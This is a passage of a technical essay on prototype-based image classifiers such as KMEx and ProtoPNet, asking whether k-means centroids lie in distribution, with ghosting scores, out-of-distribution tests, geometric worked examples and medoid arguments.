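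Computing the peaks directly might not give better prototypes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang warn that density estimates in many dimensions tend to have spurious peaks where data are sparse, for example around outliers. The average of a hundred embeddings is much steadier. I therefore expect the approximation to lose little where clusters are compact, but the radius bound already gives a good guarantee for those clusters.

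### Prototypes that no image uses

Other models tie their prototypes less closely to the data. FLINT's prototypes are network weights, and ProtoVAE learns its prototypes as free parameters. ProtoVAE's training includes geometrical penalties for badly arranged prototypes, but these only discourage bad positions, while the averaging in k-means makes some of them impossible.

Gautam and colleagues measured one possible consequence, which they call ghosting. A prototype is ghosted if it is never the most similar prototype for any training image. The ghosting score is the fraction of prototypes to which this happens:

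$$\text{ghosting}=1-\frac{\text{number of prototypes most similar to at least one training image}}{\text{number of prototypes}}.$$

Each image is compared with the prototypes of all classes. A score of 0 means every prototype is used, and a score of 0.5 means half of them are never used. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0 |
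| Fashion-MNIST | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0 |
| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0 |
| STL-10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0 |
| QuickDraw | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0 |

On CelebA, about 28 of ProtoPNet's 40 prototypes were ghosted. FLINT also had ghosted prototypes, with averages of 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 on CelebA, but the standard deviations between runs were larger than the averages.

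These scores matter because a viewer who sees forty faces will assume that the model uses all forty, when it may use only twelve. Gautam and colleagues interpret a ghosted prototype in a distance-based model as either out of distribution or in a low-density area.

ProtoPNet's scores probably need an at least partly different explanation, because its training periodically moves each prototype onto the embedding of a training image. The prototype is then the nearest one to that image, unless another prototype is in the same place. So either the prototypes or the embeddings shifted after the last such move, or several prototypes landed on the same image. The second explanation is plausible, since Gautam and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's prototypes for several digits looked much alike. Prototypes ghosted for that reason would be redundant, but not out of distribution.

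The way KMEx builds its prototypes almost guarantees a score of zero. When k-means has converged, each training image's embedding is at least as close to its own centroid as to any other centroid of the same class. If KMEx classifies the image correctly, the nearest prototype overall belongs to that class, so, barring ties, it is the image's own centroid. A prototype can therefore be ghosted only if KMEx misclassifies every training image in its cluster. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments, KMEx classified 100.0% of the training images correctly on MNIST and 94.9% on STL-10. It is very unlikely to misclassify every image in a cluster of about a hundred, but it could do so in a cluster of three or four, which may be why some prototypes on STL-10 went unused when Gautam and colleagues added more.

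A ghosting score of zero also doesn't show how far the prototypes are from the images, because a prototype is in use whenever it is closer to some image than the other prototypes are. If the data are again the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15, and the two prototypes are at −40 and 50, the first three numbers are closer to −40 and the last three are closer to 50. Both prototypes are therefore in use and the ghosting score is zero, even though their nearest data points are 41 and 35 units away.

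### Do centroids point the same way as the images?

Boubekki and Clemmensen test this more directly by comparing cosine similarities. The gap between class weights and class means on CUB-200 also appeared on the other two datasets and remained large with five centroids per class. The table gives the prototypes' average similarity to the embeddings of their own class and to all other embeddings.

| Prototypes | Own class, MNIST | Own class, STL-10 | Own class, CUB-200 | Others, MNIST | Others, STL-10 | Others, CUB-200 |
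|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights of the original network | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| KMEx, one centroid per class | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| KMEx, five centroids per class | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and similarities between 0.83 and 0.87 correspond to angles of about 30 to 34 degrees. The class weights therefore point well away from the images they are supposed to represent, while the centroids point much closer to them.

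The average similarities in the first row are negative for MNIST and STL-10. Since the embeddings contain no negative numbers, a vector can have a negative similarity to them only if some of its own entries are negative. At least some of the class weights on these two datasets must therefore lie outside the convex hull of the embeddings, which contains every centroid.

Part of the centroids' advantage follows from the arithmetic, though. For embeddings of equal length, the mean points in the direction with the highest possible average cosine similarity to them. Real embeddings differ in length, so this doesn't hold exactly, but class means were still almost certain to have a higher average similarity than class weights, so the useful result is how much higher it was.

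A good representative needs a high similarity to its own class and a clearly lower one to the others, and only the centroids have both. A high similarity to the own class proves little by itself, as ProtoPNet's results show. The difference between the two similarities is not enough either. On the three datasets, it is 0.53, 0.50 and 0.51 for the class weights, which equals or exceeds the 0.53, 0.50 and 0.42 for five centroids per class. This makes sense, since training selects weights that separate the classes.

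Boubekki and Clemmensen also drew a two-dimensional map of the embeddings for twenty species of sparrow. The class weights were scattered across it and rarely fell near their own species, even after rescaling to the typical length of that species' embeddings. The KMEx prototypes lay within their clusters. This is weaker evidence than the table because such maps distort distances. But the table uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it misses one way a centroid differs from the embeddings it averages. The centroid is shorter than their root-mean-square length because differences between them partly cancel out.

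Boubekki and Clemmensen's own conclusion is more cautious than the claim in the KMEx paper. They write that centroids are "more likely to be closer to the data" than class weights are. Their results support this comparison well, but it doesn't settle whether a centroid is close enough to count as in distribution.

### Averaging is not enough

The experiment with bisecting k-means shows how little some of these guarantees are worth on their own. When Gautam and colleagues replaced ordinary k-means with this method, accuracy fell on every dataset they tested:

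| Dataset | KMEx accuracy (%) | With bisecting k-means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 75.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 62.0 |
| SVHN | 92.4 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 51.1 |
| STL-10 | 91.9 | 58.9 |
| QuickDraw | 86.6 | 26.4 |

Every prototype in the last column is also a mean of real embeddings. It lies in their convex hull, its cluster contains at least one image, and the nearest member is within the cluster's root-mean-square radius. The difference is in which embeddings are averaged. *Bisecting K-Means and Regular K-Means Performance Comparison*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates how bisecting k-means builds each new split on the previous ones, so the first split remains however many clusters follow.

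A bad first split can leave bisecting k-means with a much worse clustering than ordinary k-means can find. Take the numbers −1, 1, 8, 12, 19 and 21, which form three natural pairs. The best division into two clusters separates 8 from 12, which breaks up the middle pair. To get a third cluster, bisecting k-means then splits one of the halves, for example into {−1, 1} and {8}, and leaves {12, 19, 21} with a centroid at 17.3. The total squared distance is 46.7. Ordinary k-means can find the three pairs, for a total of 12. The radius bound holds for both solutions, but it is much weaker for {12, 19, 21}.

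However, coarse clusters can't easily explain the whole loss of accuracy, since one centroid per class, the coarsest possible division, classified about as well as five per class. This strengthens the suspicion that the implementation was at fault. For example, accuracy could fall this far if the implementation let clusters mix images from different classes. The centroids would still be means of real embeddings, but an average of a 4 and a 9 represents neither digit well.

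The mean of an entire training set is an extreme case. It lies in the convex hull of the images, and some image is within the root-mean-square radius, but that radius is the spread of the whole dataset and the mean represents no particular class. Whether k-means centroids can be expected to be in distribution therefore depends on how tight the clusters are, and none of the scores in Gautam and colleagues' evaluation measures the distance from a centroid to its nearest images.

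## Can a centroid still lie where there are no images?

A centroid can still lie where there are no images. The mean of points arranged in a ring, for example, lies in the hole, however many points the ring has. Real embeddings are harder to judge, partly because researchers use several tests for being out of distribution, and a centroid can pass one and fail another.

### Density, typicality and distance

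Most out-of-distribution tests are designed to detect unfamiliar images. Those that work on embeddings accept any vector of the right dimension, so they can also be used on centroids. Each test computes a score, and the user sets a threshold so that most ordinary images pass, often 95%.

The density test estimates a density $f$ for the embeddings and rejects a point $z$ if $f(z)$ is too low. It suits the idea that prototypes should lie at peaks of $f$, since the highest peak always passes.

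However, a high density at a point may not mean that images lie there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure of generative models, which learn a density for their training images and can produce new ones. A model called Glow, trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, gave higher densities to the house numbers of SVHN than to those photographs. Another model, trained on the clothes of Fashion-MNIST, gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, although nobody had seen it generate one. The paper's proposed explanation is that a region can be very dense and still be so small that almost no images fall in it.

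Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test for typicality. The quantity $-\log f(z)$ measures how surprising a point is. Let $H$ be its average over the data, also known as the entropy. A point is typical if

$$\big|-\log f(z)-H\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. A point fails if it is much more surprising than usual, but also if it is much less surprising.

Typicality is still in use. *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to single inputs with diffusion models, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies it to the inputs of language models. However, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that on tabular data, typicality was worse than plain density at detecting anomalies on every overall measure.

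The distance test doesn't require a density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales all embeddings to length 1 and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest training image. If that distance is too large, the image counts as out of distribution. With $k=1$ and no scaling, this is the distance between a prototype and the training image that illustrates it, so this test is the most directly relevant to the pictures.

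Passing the nearest-neighbour test is only moderate evidence that a centroid is in distribution. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the test accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images but also 29% of images from five other datasets. The Mahalanobis distance, which models each class as a Gaussian, accepted 38% of those. Training that pulls images of the same class together reduced the nearest-neighbour figure from 29% to 11%. Nearest-neighbour distance remains a standard choice, and *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, includes it among 17 detection methods.

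There is no neutral way to choose between the tests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that density depends on the coordinates used, and that the choice between notions of typicality can be arbitrary. For example, scaling embeddings to length 1 can change which of two points lies in the denser region.

They also show that tests on embeddings can miss unfamiliar images. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the embeddings of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A centroid that passes such a test lies among the embeddings of training images, but embeddings of other kinds of images may lie there too.

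### A ring of images

Suppose eight images are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and form one cluster. The centroid is the middle of the circle, at distance 1 from every image, while neighbouring images are only 0.77 apart. The centroid fails the distance test because it is farther from its nearest image than any image is from its nearest neighbour. This is also the worst case the radius bound allows, since every image is exactly one root-mean-square radius from the centroid.

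In the density test, whether a centroid appears to lie in a low-density region depends on how much one blurs the data. With a bell curve of width 0.3 on each image, the estimated density at the centroid is 3% of the density at an image. With a width of 1, it is 30% higher than at an image.

Centroids lie closer to their nearest images when there are more clusters. The distance is 0.47 with two clusters of four neighbours each, and 0.38 with four clusters of two. Both are well below 0.77, so these centroids pass the test.

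More images make the test harder to pass. With 1,000 images spaced evenly around the circle and five clusters, each centroid lies about 0.06 inside the circle, but neighbouring images are only 0.006 apart. It would take about 17 clusters for each centroid to be as close to an image as neighbouring images are to each other.

Photographs of one bird taken from every side could form a ring, because a full turn leads back to the first view. Gentler curves have the same effect to a smaller degree, because the average of points on an arc lies on its inner side. Alcacer and colleagues mention a similar limitation of archetypal analysis, whose representatives are also averages of data and may not suit data on a curved surface.

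Photographs of birds also differ in lighting, background, plumage and other features, so their embeddings scatter in many directions around any such curve. This scatter increases the distance between neighbouring images, so a centroid can pass the distance test more easily.

### A cloud in 512 dimensions

At the opposite extreme, suppose there is only scatter, and the embeddings of 1,000 images follow a round Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 512 directions. An image's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squares that average 1, so its distance is about $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$. This distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so even the nearest of the 1,000 images is about 20 away from the centre.

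The images therefore form a thin shell around an empty middle. This happens only in many dimensions. In two dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 images would typically be about 0.04 from the centre.

The centroid of all the images is about 0.7 from the true centre, so it lies deep inside the shell. The three tests judge it as follows:

- The density test passes it. The density at the centre is the highest anywhere, about $e^{256}$ times the density at a typical image.
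- The typicality test rejects it. For this Gaussian, $|-\log f(z)-H|$ equals $\tfrac12\big|512-\|z\|^2\big|$. This is 256 at the centre, while for images the quantity inside the bars, halved, has a standard deviation of only 16.
- The distance test passes it. Two images are typically 32 apart, and an image's own nearest neighbour is about 29 away, compared with 20 for the centroid.

No images lie near the centroid, yet it is closer to an image than the images are to one another. Both are true because everything in this space is far from everything else.

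A prototype can pass the distance test without closely resembling the picture shown for it. The nearest image is 20 away and an average one 22.6, so the picture is only about 10% closer to the prototype than a randomly chosen image would be. The images also lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centroid, so most of what makes the pictured image differ from the centroid is peculiar to that image.

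### Embeddings of length one

If a method scales all embeddings to length 1, they lie on the surface of a ball. Suppose the cosine similarity between any two images is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The squared length of their mean $m$ is the average over all pairs, including each image paired with itself:

$$\|m\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} z_i\cdot z_j\approx 0.5.$$

The mean therefore has a length of about 0.71 and lies inside the ball, where no scaled embedding can be. A density defined on the surface assigns the mean no probability. But the mean is 0.71 from each image, while the images are 1 apart, so it easily passes the distance test.

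Stretching the mean to length 1 puts it back on the surface. Its distance to each image grows slightly, to 0.77, still less than 1. An embedding could lie at the stretched mean, but it wouldn't be typical. Every image is at an angle of 45 degrees to the mean, so the images surround it and leave the middle empty, much as in the Gaussian example.

The test of Sun and colleagues scales every vector to the same length before measuring distances, so it gives the short mean and the stretched one the same score. KMEx uses unscaled Euclidean distances, which change when the mean is shorter.

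### Which example is closest to real embeddings?

Sun and colleagues formally tested the embeddings of each class and rejected the hypothesis that they were normally distributed, so the pure Gaussian model is wrong in at least one respect.

The middle of the embedding space does seem to be empty, though. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) found that the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, lie on an ellipsoid shell, like the skin of a stretched ball. The mean of the whole dataset would lie inside this shell.

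Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the shell's thickness using 5,000 photographs and a version of CLIP with 768 numbers per embedding. They first whitened the embeddings, giving them mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The average distance from the centre was 27.4, close to the 27.7 of a Gaussian. The standard deviation was 3.9, compared with 0.65 for Gaussian data processed in the same way, so the shell is about six times as thick as a Gaussian one. But the average distance from the centre is still seven standard deviations. The five other encoders they tested had shells between 6.3 and 7.6 times as thick as a Gaussian's.

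Whitening probably makes the middle look emptier than it is for k-means, because it weights all directions equally, including those in which the embeddings barely vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate that CLIP's variation is concentrated in fewer directions, with an effective rank of 95 out of 768. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, has an effective rank of 205. In a Gaussian with equal variance in 95 directions, a typical image is 9.7 from the centre and the nearest of 1,000 is about 7.5 away. The region around the centre is still largely empty, but the nearest image is now 23% closer to the centre than a typical one.

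#### Intrinsic dimension

Effective rank can overstate how many ways the images vary, because it counts the linear directions a dataset spans. A ring spans two directions, but one number is enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1.

Whether a centroid has images nearby depends on both the intrinsic dimension and how much the surface bends within a single cluster. If the dimension is low and the surface is nearly flat, images crowd together and the centroid of a tight cluster is likely to have one close by. If the dimension is low but the surface curves strongly within a cluster, the centroid can lie off the surface, as in the ring. If the dimension is high, the images again tend to lie in a shell around the centroid.

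#### Classes that shrink towards their means

When a network keeps training long after it classifies all its training images correctly, the embeddings of each class tend to contract around their mean. This is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every image in a class would have the same embedding, and the centroid would equal that embedding.

The networks used to test KMEx were not close to complete collapse, which would give an average cosine similarity of 1 between each class mean and the embeddings in that class. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured 0.88 on MNIST, 0.79 on STL-10 and 0.93 on CUB-200.

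These similarities also give a rough idea of how much length the centroids lose. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity to the mean is exactly the length of the mean:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos(z_i,m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{z_i\cdot m}{\|m\|}=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|}=\|m\|.$$

If the embeddings had equal lengths, the class means would therefore be about 12% shorter than the image embeddings on MNIST, 21% shorter on STL-10 and 7% shorter on CUB-200. In the six encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak tested, the standard deviation of embedding length was between 2% and 7% of the average, so the means for MNIST and STL-10 would be noticeably short by that standard. The ResNet34 in the KMEx experiments was not among those encoders, and its embeddings may vary more in length.

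Partial collapse can also leave a centroid in a gap between images. If a class contracts evenly around its mean, the distance from the centroid to the nearest image shrinks by the same factor as the distances between images, so their ratio stays the same. If birds in flight and perched birds form two groups with a gap between them, the gap is still there after the contraction, on a smaller scale. Neural collapse makes a centroid safer mainly in relation to other classes, which become relatively farther away.

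Of the three examples, the one with embeddings of length 1 is probably the best guide, if adjusted for an average similarity above 0.5 and some variation in length. A centroid is then likely to lie somewhat inside the region where the images are, and to be closer to its nearest image than most images are to theirs. It would tend to pass the distance test but fail a strict typicality test. Strong curvature within a cluster could make it fail the distance test too.

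### The nearest thing to a measurement

The closest published measurement concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), another tool for explaining networks. An SAE learns a large dictionary of vectors, called atoms, and approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers interpret the atoms much as they do prototypes. In the common TopK version, each sum includes only a fixed number of atoms, those with the largest weights.

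Training can move ordinary atoms anywhere in the embedding space. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping them close to the data. It first runs k-means on the embeddings of image patches from ImageNet, which gives 32,000 centroids. In the strict version, every atom is a weighted average of these centroids, so it lies in their convex hull. In the relaxed version, RA-SAE, an atom can also move a short distance outside the hull.

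To measure how far atoms are from real data, Fel and colleagues define an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. With $K$ atoms $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and patch embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it is

$$\text{OOD score}=1-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\cos(p_i,z_j).$$

For each atom, one finds the patch whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The score is 1 minus the average of these similarities, so it is 0 if every atom points in exactly the same direction as some real patch. These are the results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2:

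| Method | Where the atoms can lie | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | anywhere | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | anywhere | 0.551 |
| Vanilla SAE | anywhere | 0.451 |
| Semi-NMF | anywhere | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | weighted averages of data | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | near weighted averages of centroids | 0.060 |

JumpReLU and vanilla SAEs limit the number of active atoms in other ways, and the two NMF methods are older techniques for splitting data into additive parts. A score of 0.551 means an atom and its best match have an average cosine similarity of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. For RA-SAE, the similarity is 0.94 and the angle is about 20 degrees.

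The gap between free and constrained atoms is large, which fits the idea that averages of data stay closer to the data than freely learned vectors do. But these scores do not cover the k-means centroids themselves. An RA-SAE atom can average several centroids from different parts of the space, so it could lie farther from any real patch than a centroid does. On the other hand, 32,000 clusters divide the data much more finely than KMEx's five clusters per class, so Fel and colleagues' starting centroids may be unusually close to real patches.

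#### The convex hull is not what keeps the score low

Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on the score. If an atom averages embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, its score is at most 1 minus the largest weight in the average. For a centroid of 100 images, each weight is 0.01, so the bound is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing.

The mean of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ to each of them, so the true score in that case would be 0.9. Such a centroid would score far worse than the free atoms of a TopK SAE, even though it is in the convex hull. A centroid gets a low score only when the embeddings it averages point in similar directions, as they do in a good cluster.

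This leads to a useful limit for KMEx. A prototype's similarity to its best match cannot be lower than its average similarity to the images of its class. From the averages that Boubekki and Clemmensen published, the OOD score of the KMEx prototypes can therefore be at most:

| Prototypes per class | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Five | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

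The actual scores are probably lower, because the best match should be well above average. The encoder and data differ from those of Fel and colleagues, and whole images are not patches, so a close comparison with 0.060 would mean little. But all six limits are far below 0.551.

A model can also get a low score simply because all its embeddings point in nearly the same direction. ProtoPNet's embeddings do, so the same calculation limits its score to between 0.00 and 0.05.

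#### Does the critique of Archetypal SAE affect the score?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute a different claim about the method, that it is stable. A dictionary is stable if retraining produces nearly the same atoms. Fel and colleagues start the atoms of every run from the same k-means centroids, so the dictionaries match exactly before training begins.

To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the convex hull, Brzozowski and Chung trained dictionaries on DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits. They measured the distance between matching atoms from two runs as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.433 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones. It fell to 0.068 when they kept the shared start but removed the convex-hull constraint, so the constraint had made the runs less alike.

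This objection doesn't apply directly to the OOD score, which compares a single dictionary with the data rather than two runs with each other. But it suggests another reason why RA-SAE scores so well. If atoms start at centroids, their closeness to the data may come more from k-means than from the constraint. That would favor KMEx, but it is a guess without scores for the atoms at the start of training. The atoms may also have moved away from the centroids during training. In the rabbit experiment, two archetypal runs started from identical atoms and ended 0.243 apart, so the atoms in at least one run had moved considerably.

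A second objection concerns cosine similarity. The DINOv2 centroids in the rabbit experiment had an average pairwise similarity of 0.298, which fell to nearly zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean from all the embeddings. The embeddings therefore share a common component, and any average of them also contains it. A free atom doesn't have to contain this component, so the OOD score may favour constrained atoms for a reason that has little to do with matching particular patches.

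Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would remove the common component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The component's effect is probably modest either way. If it contributed 0.298 to each of RA-SAE's best matches, removing it would lower their average similarity from 0.94 to about 0.91. RA-SAE's score would rise from 0.06 to about 0.09, still far below those of the free atoms.

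### Testing the centroids directly

No published study appears to have run an out-of-distribution detector on k-means prototypes. Researchers have instead used prototypes to detect out-of-distribution images. *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (2024) bases its detector on the distance from a new image to the closest class centroid. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) includes a version that detects outliers by their distance to the nearest k-means prototype. Such detectors can't test whether the prototypes themselves are out of distribution, because each prototype is at distance zero from itself and so always gets the best possible score.

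A direct test would compare the centroids with images that played no part in training:

1. Set aside some images of each class before training the encoder.
2. Train the encoder on the remaining images and compute the centroids from their embeddings.
3. Measure the distance from each centroid to its nearest training image.
4. Do the same for each image that was set aside.
5. Rank each centroid's distance among those of the held-out images of its class.

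The test adds little work because KMEx already calculates the distances when it looks for the nearest training images in the third step. The threshold comes from the held-out images, which is safer than deriving it from a Gaussian formula. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that Gaussian thresholds for whitened embeddings were wrong by orders of magnitude, even though the distances ranked the images well.

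A centroid fails the distance test if it is farther from the training data than 95% of the held-out images. One failure proves little, since about 5% of ordinary images fail as well. At that rate, two or three of the 50 STL-10 prototypes would normally fail, so fifteen failures would be abnormal.

A centroid is also unusual if it is closer to the training data than almost every held-out image. In the Gaussian example, the centroid's distance of 20 would stand out clearly against the images' 29. The ranking can therefore serve as a rough typicality test that doesn't require a density. Comparing the lengths of the centroids with those of the held-out images would show whether averaging has pulled the centroids inwards.

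A centroid has a small advantage over a held-out image because it is the average of the images it is compared with. Leaving one image out of a cluster of $n$ when computing the centroid multiplies that image's distance to the centroid by $n/(n-1)$. The increase is 1% for a cluster of 100 but 33% for a cluster of four, so small clusters need this correction.

The test also needs points that should fail it. The original classifier's weight vectors, rescaled to the typical length of an embedding, are good candidates because they point well away from the images of their class. If they pass as easily as the centroids, the test is too lenient to support a conclusion about either.

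Repeating the measurement with more clusters would help explain a large gap. In the ring of eight images, a second cluster more than halved the distance to the nearest image, but in the 512-dimensional Gaussian, a few more clusters would barely change it. If the gap shrinks quickly, the class probably curves or contains separate groups, and more prototypes will give better pictures. If the gap stays about the same, the images differ in too many ways for a few prototypes to come close to them.

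## What changes when a real image stands in for the centroid?

Even if a centroid fails an out-of-distribution test, the training image nearest to it is a real photograph that is meaningful in its own right. If the search stays within the cluster, that image is the cluster's medoid, the member with the smallest sum of squared distances to the other members.

### The picture is the cluster's medoid

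The proof is short, because the identity behind k-means also applies when the candidate point is itself an image. For a cluster $S$ with centroid $m$ and any member $z_j$,

$$\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-z_j\|^2=\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-m\|^2+|S|\,\|z_j-m\|^2.$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every member, so the total on the left is smallest for the member nearest to $m$.

The cluster of four woodpeckers shows this in numbers:

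| Photograph | Distance to the centroid | Total squared distance to the others |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.95 | 37 |
| (4, 0) | 2.80 | 53 |
| (0, 4) | 3.13 | 61 |
| (2, 1) | 0.56 | 23 |

The centroid's own total is 21.75, so the photograph at (2, 1) represents the cluster almost as well as the centroid does.

Let $r$ be a cluster's root-mean-square radius and $d$ the distance from the centroid to the picture. The cluster's members lie at an average squared distance of $r^2$ from the centroid and $r^2+d^2$ from the picture. Since $d$ is at most $r$, the picture's average is at most double the centroid's. The picture's average is 6% higher than the centroid's for the woodpeckers and about 78% higher for the Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions.

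The definition of a medoid doesn't involve the centroid, so the picture is still the most central member even if the centroid lies in a hole. But it may be little or no more central than other members. In the ring of eight images, every image is equally far from the centroid, so all eight are medoids and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Finding a medoid usually means comparing every pair of members. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022) uses the same decomposition to avoid these comparisons when picking a typical map from a large sample of electoral district maps. For a CelebA cluster of about 4,000 faces, the shortcut replaces about 8 million comparisons with 4,000.

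Squaring the distances can change which image is chosen. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 have a mean of 4, and the nearest of them is 3, so 3 is the medoid under squared distance. Under ordinary distance the medoid is 2, whose distances to the others add up to 16, compared with 17 for 3. *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (2023) notes that the medoid is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but its illustration uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Under squared distance the medoid is the image nearest the mean, so a few odd photographs can change which picture a viewer sees.

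KMEx also chooses its medoids only after k-means has fixed the clusters. K-medoids instead searches for the clusters and their medoids together. *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) explains that, with squared distances, the k-medoids objective is almost that of k-means, except that each centre has to be a data point. K-medoids might divide a class differently and find better representatives.

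Searching the whole training set for the image nearest the centroid may return one from outside the cluster instead of the medoid. This is a reason to doubt the centroid as a prototype, and a stronger one if the image comes from another class.

### When the picture and the decision disagree

KMEx measures distances to centroids, but a viewer compares the new photograph with the pictures. The two comparisons can favour different classes.

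Suppose that embeddings are single numbers and that each class has one prototype. Class A has training images at −2.5, −2 and 4.5, so its centroid is 0 and its picture is the image at −2. Class B has images at 4, 4 and 7, so its centroid is 5 and its picture, if the search stays within the class, is an image at 4. A new image arrives at 2:

| | Class A | Class B | Nearer class |
|---|---|---|---|
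| Distance to the centroid | 2 | 3 | A |
| Distance to the picture | 4 | 2 | B |

KMEx predicts A, but a viewer who could judge distances in the embedding space perfectly would expect B from the pictures. This mismatch occurs for every new image between 1 and 2.5, because the midpoint between the pictures is 1 and the midpoint between the centroids is 2.5.

Class A's image at 4.5 causes this by pulling the class's centroid into an empty region. A search of the whole training set would reveal the problem, because this image is only 0.5 from class B's centroid and would become the image shown for class B.

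There is a simple condition under which the two comparisons must agree. Let $d_p$ be the distance from a prototype $p$ to its picture. By the triangle inequality, a new image's distance to the picture differs from its distance to the prototype by at most $d_p$. If $p$ is the nearest prototype to the new image $z$, the nearest picture has the predicted class whenever

$$\|z-p'\|-\|z-p\|>d_p+d_{p'}$$

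for every prototype $p'$ of every other class. In the earlier example with woodpeckers and gulls, the left side is 1.93 and the right side is 1.56, so the pictures support the prediction. In the one-number example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3, so there is no guarantee.

In many dimensions, the pictures can be much worse at separating the classes than the centroids are. Take two classes that each form a cloud like the 512-dimensional Gaussian, with their centres 10 apart. The halfway point between the centroids is 5 standard deviations from either centre, so the centroids misclassify about three images in ten million. Now replace each centroid with its nearest image, which is about 20 away in a direction of its own. The line between the two pictures is about

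$$\sqrt{10^2+20^2+20^2}=30$$

units long, and most of that length reflects details peculiar to the two pictures. Along this line, the class centres are only $10\times10/30\approx3.3$ apart. The halfway point is then 1.7 standard deviations from each centre, and about 5% of images fall on the wrong side.

Real embeddings vary in fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller. It is easy to measure for a given model by classifying the test images once with the centroids and once with the real images that replace them, and counting the disagreements.

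### Moving the prototype onto the image

ProtoPNet removes the mismatch by computing with the picture itself. Training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from its own class, a step called projection. Finally, it retrains the last layer, which turns similarities into class scores.

*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the method to signs of epilepsy in brain recordings, gives two reasons for projection. Projection ties each prototype to an actual example, and it keeps prototypes out of regions with no connection to the training data. Projection happens only a few times during training, and the prototypes move freely in between, so the second reason holds only at the moment of projection.

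Moving a prototype can change the model's predictions, and *This Looks Like That* includes a theorem on when it doesn't. ProtoPNet's similarity to a prototype at distance $t$ is $\log\frac{t^2+1}{t^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Consider an image that the model classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let $b$ be its position before the move, $a$ its position afterwards, and $z$ the image's nearest patch to $b$. The theorem assumes that for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

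- the patch $z$ is still the image's nearest one after the move
- for prototypes of the correct class, $\|a-b\|\le(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,\|z-b\|$ and $\|z-b\|\le\sqrt{1-\delta}$
- for prototypes of other classes, $\|a-b\|\le\theta\,\|z-b\|-\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$
- every class has the same number $m'$ of prototypes, and its score is the sum of the similarities to them

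Then the correct class's score falls by at most

$$\Delta=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other class's score rises by more than $\Delta$. If the two highest scores were at least $2\Delta$ apart before the move, the prediction stays the same.

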